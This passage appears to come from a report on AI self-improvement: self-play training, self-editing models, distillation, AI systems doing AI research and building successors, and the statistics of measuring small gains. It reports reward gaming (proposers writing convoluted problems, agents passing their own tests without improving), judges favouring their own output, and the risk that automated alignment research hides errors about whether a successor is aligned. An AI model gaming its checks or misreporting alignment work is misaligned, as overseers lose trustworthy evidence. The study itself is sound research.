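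Zhao and colleagues used the Python programming language. In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to work out one of the three from the others: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success on a problem, the proposer's reward is:

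$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts scores 0.875, and one that it always or never solves scores zero. The only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-weight coding model's average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which was not part of self-play. Larger models gained more (5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion), and the smallest levelled off after about 200 steps on tasks like those in training. "Zero data" applies only to this stage, because all these models had already been trained on enormous amounts of human text.

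The most important use of Python in this loop may be to reject bad problems. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar system with and without a filter that admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The untrained model predicted 14 per cent of outputs correctly. With the filter, accuracy rose to between 67 and 71 per cent, even when the reward was how many of the model's 16 attempts agreed with each other. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under every reward tested, including one based on Python's real output. The proposer had started writing programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn.

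The filter prevented collapse, but the model still stopped improving at about step 440. It had learned quickly for 160 steps and then more slowly from old problems. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of proposed problems were still usable. Admitting some faulty programs didn't help.

Proposers can also satisfy the reward with problems that are hard for no useful reason. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this in formal mathematics, where software checks every proof. When they rewarded problems only for difficulty, over 80 per cent ended up as convoluted statements strung together with "or". To fix this, they started from 3,323 existing problems, had the model write a simpler related problem for each unsolved one, and used another copy of the model to score relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-weight model had solved more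 of the 3,323 than a 671-billion-weight model did with four attempts at each, but the small model had trained on those problems throughout and used 6.3 million generations, compared with the large model's roughly 13,000 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, and Bailey and colleagues estimate that their method's solve rate would level off 7 per cent higher than that.

In theory, the supply of useful problems needn't run out. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the theorems are closely enough connected and the prover reliably learns from nearby ones. Real mathematics and real provers may not meet those conditions.

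For writing and conversation, the evaluator is usually another model, and the solver can improve beyond what that model can judge. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found in *J-Zero* that two earlier self-play methods peaked after two rounds. Their system improved for about three rounds with a fixed judge. When they trained the judge as well, scores were still rising at round ten, by which point they had gone from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks and from 44.9 to 54.4 on checkable ones.

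Training a judge on its own verdicts would reinforce its mistakes, so Chu and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers whose ranking they could predict. The solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solved sub-problems should be better than one written in a single attempt. Judgments from an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the first assumption 88 per cent of the time at the start and about 66 per cent later. They matched the second only 21 per cent of the time in round one, rising to 70 or 80 per cent once the solver had improved. So the second kind of label was mostly wrong at first, and the useful training signal in the early rounds came mainly from the first kind. The judge began as a ready-made model of human preferences, so "zero data" is an overstatement here too.

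Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the human text as well. They started with two networks of random weights. One writes tiny programs, and the other learns to predict the bytes that the programs print. They chose to reward programs that push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. They had first considered rewarding programs for being hard to predict, but that would also reward random noise, which teaches nothing. The learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images and music that it had never trained on, though the researchers used some text and DNA data to choose settings such as the learning rate. This is evidence that self-play can teach general patterns such as repetition and nesting, though it can't teach facts such as the capital of France.

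### Models that write their own training updates

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to improving how a model improves itself. The model reads a passage and writes notes for its own training. A program trains a copy of the model on the notes, then asks the copy questions without showing it the passage. If the copy does well, the program trains the original model to write notes like those.

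Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 per cent correct answers. Training on the notes SEAL wrote after two rounds gave 47.0 per cent, slightly more than training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. As the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Each candidate set of notes needs its own small training run, which took 30 to 45 seconds, so this feedback takes far more computation than checking a sum. The model learns to write better training material, but the procedure that judges and selects it stays the same.

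### New abilities or more reliable ones?

These loops can train only on answers that the model manages to produce. Do they add abilities, or do they only make the model use the ones it has more reliably? Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. For a problem with success probability $p$:

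$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Before, 1 attempt | Before, 256 attempts | After, 1 attempt | After, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 16% | 99.7% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as good as the original when each gets one attempt at a problem, but when each gets 256 attempts and the answers can be checked, it solves only half the range of problems that the original does.

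Real models show a milder version. In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that original models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts, and argued that the training adds no reasoning ability. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on 500 competition problems, where GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5 to 77.5 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 96.2 to 93.0, but they dispute the conclusion. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100 per cent, so further training on it can't raise that score and may narrow the model's range. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but failed 256 times on a larger number that the original had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

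This still doesn't prove that the training created an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and no finite number of failures can show that its chance of success was zero.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find which tokens (words or parts of words) accounted for the gain from training. Training had raised a small model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They had the untrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4 per cent of tokens and raised the untrained model's score to 18.4 per cent. With no other change, making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its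 score to 13.2 per cent.

So the untrained model could already write 96 per cent of a good answer, which supports the view that training mostly brings out what is there. But when it used its own first choice for the remaining choices, it scored only 14.7. Another method, which makes a model's likelier answers even more likely without training, gave no consistent gain on AIME. The training seems to have taught the model to make better decisions at a few key points, using skills it mostly had already.

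Studies of the network's internal activity also differ in their conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which outputs the model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly active by the end. The findings are compatible because they concern different features, but neither shows what the model could have done with more attempts.

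Reliability matters even if nothing else improves. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it completes 82 per cent. But the loss of range is a serious problem for a loop that is meant to continue. Before training, the model had a 15 per cent chance of solving problem B at least once in eight attempts, which would have given it something to learn from. Afterwards it had no chance. Bailey and colleagues saw this happen in self-play, where the proposer got too little feedback once the solver's answers became too uniform.

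### Distillation

A model can also learn from another model's output. In distillation, a "student" trains on a "teacher's" answers, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information. The student can inherit from the teacher without copying its weights, so the two can differ in size and design.

Training a model on another model's answers can take much less compute than having it discover the same behaviour itself. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers from its R1 model, and the smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics exam. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size gave 47.0 per cent. A model trained this way also inherits faults, some of them invisible in the text it learns from, and repeated training on model output can degrade successive models.

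Distillation works best when the teacher is better than the student, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the most advanced models have no better teacher. One workaround is to give a copy of the model extra information, such as a worked solution, and train the original to match the copy's output. The survey by Chen and colleagues finds that the student often learns the wrong thing this way, because a model that has seen the solution writes tersely. Copying that terseness can undo the student's habit of checking its work. *π-Play* (2026) uses such a teacher to train search agents, which improved substantially in the first round and gained little or nothing after the second.

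### Changing weights or changing the harness

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, point out that extra computation on one task can feed a lasting change: a model can search at length for a good answer, then train on it so that it needs less searching next time. Weights and harness are both places to store the result, with different advantages:

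| | Weights | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a change | Many scored attempts and a training run | An edit to some files, plus trials |
| Cost in use | No extra text to read | Added instructions take up input on each call |
| Persistence | Lost if a new model starts from scratch, unless developers reuse the data | Can move to a new model, but may not suit it |
| Reversibility | Restoring saved weights also removes everything learned since | Someone can delete a single line |
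| Inspection | Billions of numbers, which researchers can only partly interpret | Anyone can read the text and compare versions |

A harness change can be easy to make and read without improving the agent. Chen and colleagues' survey cites a benchmark on which human-written instructions raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while model-written instructions brought no measurable gain. Training has an advantage here because the model can learn a lesson without first putting it into words.

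A harness change is also harder to undo once it has spread. A developer who keeps the old weights can restore them after a bad training run. But if agents share a library of skills, a faulty skill may have reached many of them before anyone deletes the original.

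## AI systems that do AI research and build their successors

A self-editing harness or a training loop changes one part of a system, and people arrange the rest. Making a new model at an AI company involves many more steps. Researchers choose a question, gather data, design a training method, write code and try ideas on small models. Then the company commits thousands of chips to a large training run, tests the result and decides whether to release it. AI systems now help at every stage, though far more at some than others.

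Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research and development (AI R&D) into more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The table below follows one model from first question to release.

| Stage | What AI does now | What people decide | What the successor inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Surveys the literature, suggests ideas | Which problems matter, and which to drop | Research notes, including lists of failed ideas |
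| Data | Writes, labels and filters examples | Which sources to use and what behaviour to aim for | Datasets and selection rules |
| Algorithm | Searches for variants that score better | What to optimise, which changes to adopt | The training recipe |
| Code | Writes most of it at some companies | What to build | The codebase, including its bugs |
| Small experiments | Sets up runs, fixes crashes, analyses results | Which results to trust and follow up | Results, and settings that worked |
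| Large training run | Watches for faults and traces their causes | Whether to commit the computing power, pause or stop | The weights, if the next model starts from them |
| Evaluation | Plays difficult users, grades answers, reviews code | Which tests count and what score is good enough | Tests and records of failures |
| Release | Fixes faults in the running service | Whether to release the model, and with what limits | Reports of problems found in use |

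AI does the most work in the middle rows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of coding agents used by the company's researchers by Epoch AI's phases. In January 2026, most of this output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind of work had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Several teams had held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding them.

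Favaro and Clark describe an upgrade at Anthropic that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, work they say would normally take two to three days. A repair like this stays in the codebase, so it also helps in training the next model.

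Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small network, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But a test program probably has far more room for improvement than code that specialists have already spent months tuning, so Google's experience with AlphaEvolve is a better guide to what AI can save in production.

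### AlphaEvolve: searching for better code

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that Alexander Novikov, Ngân Vũ and colleagues described in a 2025 white paper. It improves a program as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
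3. Google's Gemini models reply with edits. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The scoring function runs the edited program, starting with quick tests so that bad versions fail cheaply.
5. The new version and its score go into the database, which keeps a varied set of programs as well as the top scorers. The process then returns to step 2.

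Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of programs, but it does not change its own code. An engineer chooses what it evolves, and at Google that included code used to train Gemini.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, its spare processor capacity can go to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function for ranking the machines that could take a job. The function did well in simulation, so Google deployed it and found from measurements that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google preferred the function to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because engineers could read and debug it.

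AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on a chip) used in training Gemini. It made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of that time. It sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, by up to 32.5 per cent, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming Google chip.

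So Gemini helped make Gemini cheaper to train, which is recursive self-improvement in the inclusive sense. A 1 per cent saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but a successor that trains 1 per cent faster isn't noticeably better at finding the next saving. The kernel work also took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineers' work, and that speedup may matter more to the pace of research than the saving.

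### A-Evolve-Training: four rounds on a large model

Scoring a new way of training a large model takes longer than scoring a new kernel, because it requires training the model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) report on an Amazon system that tested new training methods this way for several weeks without human involvement. They entered it in a competition run by the chipmaker NVIDIA, where everyone starts from the same 30-billion-weight model and trains it to solve logic puzzles. A public leaderboard ranks the entries.

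In each round, eight identical agents start from the same training code, which people have checked. One reruns the baseline to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as changes to the data mix or the training schedule. They edit the recipe, launch the training jobs, fix whatever crashes and evaluate the results. A collector agent then writes a report on the round, and a "meta agent" uses it to rewrite the search policy for the next round.

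Almost nothing carries over except the policy, which contains the best recipe so far, the directions still worth exploring, and a growing list under the heading "Don't waste budget on". The agents keep no memory, and winning code never replaces the starting code. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents for data, training and evaluation that handed work to one another, as a human team would. This failed because each agent built on the others' intermediate results and unnoticed variations accumulated.

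| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Nothing (baseline written by people) |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Tuned basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combined improvements, and found that chance variation hid small gains |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Trained heavily on equation puzzles, which looked like the weakest area |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalanced the data and stopped chasing the internal score |

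In round 3, the internal score rose by nine points and the leaderboard score by one. When the agents trained less on equation puzzles, the internal score for those puzzles fell but the leaderboard score didn't. The meta agent concluded that the internal score was no longer a good guide, and it asked the agents in the next round for changes that might raise the leaderboard score while lowering the internal one. The final entry ranked 8th of roughly 4,000, one point behind the best human entry, which scored 0.87.

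Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The change was sensible, but people had made it more likely by giving the meta agent fixed rules that ranked the leaderboard above the internal score and required it to watch the gap between them. The leaderboard also guided the search in every round, so the score of 0.86 is a development signal and may be slightly inflated. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once, and the last one-point gain could be due to chance. The trained puzzle-solver never joined the research, and the agents that did the research got better instructions each round without becoming more capable.

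Written instructions may still be more useful than they look. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites work on "scientific amnesia", in which automated systems improve their results from one campaign to the next without building up knowledge of method. The policy file, which includes a list of dead ends, is a simple remedy. The same system has since post-trained models of 120 and 550 billion weights from start to finish, but the competition has no human entries with models that large for comparison.

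### What "90 per cent of the code" and "26 per cent of the work" mean

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026 it had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Favaro and Clark. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude made over 90 per cent of code contributions in September.

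These percentages measure only who wrote the code. An engineer normally still decides what the code should do and directs the work, so AI's share of the engineering is smaller than its share of the code. The amount of code is even harder to interpret. Favaro and Clark report that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing puts the figure at more than 45 times for the third quarter. The two figures may not count exactly the same thing, but Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to have become five times as productive over one summer. Favaro and Clark say that even the figure of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and their colleagues gave lower estimates of how much faster they worked.

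The mismatch has several causes. A long program can do the same job as a short one. When code is easier to produce, people also take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because no engineer was going to spend four years on them. Finally, as coding gets faster, other steps limit progress. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and available computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

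Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure the research itself. Anthropic's own models rated R&D tasks on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output.

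*AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area measured had reached level 5.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months may reflect a transformation, but a modest change could also have produced it. If many tasks sat just below level 4 in February, a small improvement in Claude would have raised them all to that level. The ratings are also judgements by Claude models about Claude's work, and Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale "quite subjective". Outsiders have little to check the ratings against. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most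 informative.

OpenAI compares the working time of agents and people. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of one agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time was less than people's working time. An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, and starting more agents raises the total. OpenAI's data on supervision are more informative. Over six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown.

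OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's staff still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The ZGCM-1 team saw a similar division of labour, in which agents were most autonomous when running experiments and least autonomous when designing the model.

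### Research with a score to climb

Automated researchers have done best on problems where a program can score every attempt. One example is weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). It asks whether a weaker model can train a stronger one without dragging it down to its own level. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the possible gain that a method achieves:

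$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak supervisor's performance, $c$ is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers, and $s$ is the strong model's performance when it trains on the weak supervisor's answers. If $w were 60 per cent and $c$ were 80 per cent, a strong model that recovered a quarter of the gap would score 65 per cent.

Favaro and Clark report an experiment at Anthropic on supervising stronger models. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the performance gap in roughly a week, and a team of Claude agents then recovered 97 per cent. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings. They also had far more time, 800 hours in total, and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The most serious limitation is that the result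 did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, since a method for supervising stronger models is of little use if it works only on small ones.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test on ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

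For each benchmark, the program calculates the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method has closed. It combines these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ fractions together and takes the $n$th root. Suppose one method closes 40 per cent of the gap on each of three benchmarks, while another closes 80 per cent on two and nothing on the third. The second method has the higher ordinary average, 53 per cent to 40, but its geometric mean is zero because one of its fractions is zero. The program also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

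For each of the ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Every attempt began in a fresh session, so an agent knew about earlier work only from its own memory file and a shared forum and leaderboard. These records seem to have helped. In a test on sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the score from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, and removing an initial literature survey lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run.

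For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. In a more revealing second experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well on these well-defined problems.

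The same study includes a small but direct case of a model helping to build a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had received only its initial alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

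That is close, but the audit that produced the 65 per cent was also used to choose the winner, which inflates the result. The released model's training also had to address many problems besides these ten. Still, the successor received a dataset designed by another model, and on this narrow test that dataset achieved most of what a company's training programme did.

### Research without one

A lot of alignment research has no such score. For example, nobody can yet measure whether a proposed way of detecting deception will work on future models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating this research is dangerous even if the automated researchers are honest and capable. On tasks that are hard to supervise, systematic errors can get past both the automated researchers and the people who check their work. Unlike a visible failure,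 these errors would leave a company believing that it had aligned the next model when it hadn't.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge research before anyone has done it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety projects. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, and almost every model scored close enough to 50 per cent that chance could explain the result. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

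Baig and colleagues estimate that people would agree with the original label on 77 per cent of proposal pairs. They took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher who had not been in the discussion behind the label, then checked whether the higher-scoring proposal matched the label. In the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

Even the human figure overstates human judgement, because the test includes only pairs where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Before discussion and filtering, agreement was only 53 per cent. The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which project would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement would be marked wrong when it correctly disagreed with them. This is unlikely to explain scores near chance, though, because a model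 that could see what the experts saw should at least agree with them on the clearest cases.

Models do better on smaller decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This shows improvement between models, but not that Claude chooses better than people do, since all 129 moments were human mistakes. The task is also easier to learn than judging a proposal, because a wrong turn in debugging usually becomes clear within hours.

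Researchers disagree about how much the larger decisions matter. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. On that view, AI could greatly speed up development without choosing a research direction, because each person would steer far more work. But they accept that more data and computing power might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress could stall until someone has a new idea.

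The survey by Chen and colleagues divides the choice of research direction into two problems: finding out whether a line of work has succeeded, which better tests can help with, and deciding what is worth testing. In the weak-to-strong project and the study of ten failures, people decided what to test before the agents started. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list the second problem among the ways their own approach could fail, because automated researchers have nothing to improve against if a new model has a fault that nobody has built a benchmark for.

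## What feedback is worth and what it costs to check a change

Even when a benchmark exists, each score takes time and money to produce, and it can be wrong. The developers of the bug-fixing agent could check whether its new line about running tests helps by asking the agent, asking another model, trying the new version on 50 old bug reports, or letting engineers use it for a month. These options differ in delay, price, noise, coverage and resistance to gaming.

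Delay is the time between making a change and learning whether it helped. A model can assess a change in seconds, but if the test is a month of use, the next round can't build on the result until the month ends. Checking a change also uses computing power, materials and people's attention. It can use a lot of them even when the delay is short, because a company can run thousands of tests at once.

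Noise is the part of a score that varies by chance. An agent that solves half of all bug reports won't solve exactly 25 out of every 50. Running more tests averages out noise but doesn't remove bias, which pushes every score in the same direction. For example, the survey by Chen and colleagues cites a benchmark in which twelve leading models tended to be too optimistic about whether 1,099 research proposals were sound.

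Coverage is how much of what matters the feedback can detect. A project's tests may show that a bug is gone, but not that the new code is readable. Resistance to gaming is how well a score still measures what it was meant to measure once a system is trying to raise it. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that agents that write their own tests can do better on those tests without improving the policy they deploy.

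Wei gives a similar list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, arguing that AI is easier to train on a task when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the scores closely track quality. Few tasks have all of these properties, so developers usually have to do without at least one.

### From proof checkers to a model's own confidence

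Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a loop can trust them, from most to least:

| Evaluator | What a pass shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The result meets a formal specification | The specification may leave out something important |
| Tests, compilers, benchmarks | The program worked in the cases tried | Other cases may fail, and a long search can learn a fixed benchmark |
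| Learned judge (a model that grades) | The judge preferred this answer | It can't reliably grade work beyond its own competence |
| The model's own confidence or consistency | The model keeps giving this answer | It can be confidently wrong |

Reliability falls from top to bottom, but coverage grows. A model can give an opinion on almost any piece of work, while very little work comes with a formal specification. Model judges are popular partly because they agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time in one well-known study that the survey cites. The same study found that they favour their own output.

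Across the papers in the survey, self-improvement tends to be stronger where the evaluator is higher in the ranking. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Nobody has put the evaluators and the improvements on common scales and calculated the relation. Tasks with good evaluators may also be easier to improve on for other reasons, such as clearer goals. The survey includes at least one exception, a simple form of self-distillation that improved a model's coding without a verifier.

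The most reliable evaluator isn't always the easiest to use. *please measure verification burden*, a post by a proof engineer, points out that a laptop can check a proof once someone has the specification, the program and the proof, but that producing them takes most of the effort. The engineer guesses, from experience rather than measurement, that this effort varies by a factor of 10 to 100 between problem areas.

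A model's own opinion of its work is at the bottom of the ranking. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested this kind of feedback by having three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise their answers over ten rounds, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half the sequences, the model saw only its last answer and an instruction to improve it. In the other half, it also received one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a fact check.

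Without the outside check, the models changed their answers less and less. The average edit distance between successive answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. On arithmetic and code, accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. The outside check raised the amount of change by 28 per cent, from 0.148 to 0.190.

This rebound doesn't establish the restored "forward movement" that Chen and colleagues see in it, because edit distance measures how much a text changed, not whether it got better. A model will naturally rewrite more after receiving new information, and it should leave a correct answer alone. The flat accuracy is better evidence that the self-critique wasn't working, at least in these three models, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

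### The price of detecting a small gain

Suppose the bug-fixing agent solves 50 per cent of bug reports and the new line raises this to 51 per cent. The number of tasks that each version has to attempt before its developers can reliably tell the two apart is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 if the developers accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 if they want an 80 per cent chance (called the power) of detecting a real one. Near 50 per cent, each $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25, so for gaps of one point and five points:

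$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} = 39{,}200 \qquad\qquad n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed. At a dollar per attempt, confirming the one-point gain would cost $78,400 to test both versions. A benchmark with 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.1, can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more if each agent attempts each task once.

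The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which isn't true of ten bug reports about the same faulty function. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty. The test would need about nine times as many questions to bring the standard error back down to the original figure.

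Published comparisons of models often understate statistical uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't statistically significant.

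Pairing is the cheapest remedy. If both versions attempt the same tasks, both will solve the easiest ones and fail the hardest, and those tasks say nothing about which version is better. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for pass-or-fail results, uses only the tasks on which the two versions differ. If they differ on a share $d$ of tasks, the requirement for detecting a small gap $\Delta$ becomes approximately:

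$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

If the versions differ on 10 per cent of tasks, detecting a one-point gain takes 7,840 tasks instead of 39,200. If their results are unrelated, they differ on half the tasks ($d$ = 0.5) and pairing doesn't reduce the number needed. Miller's formula expresses the same reduction in terms of the correlation between the two systems' scores. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of tasks, although a worked example in the paper gives a third, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

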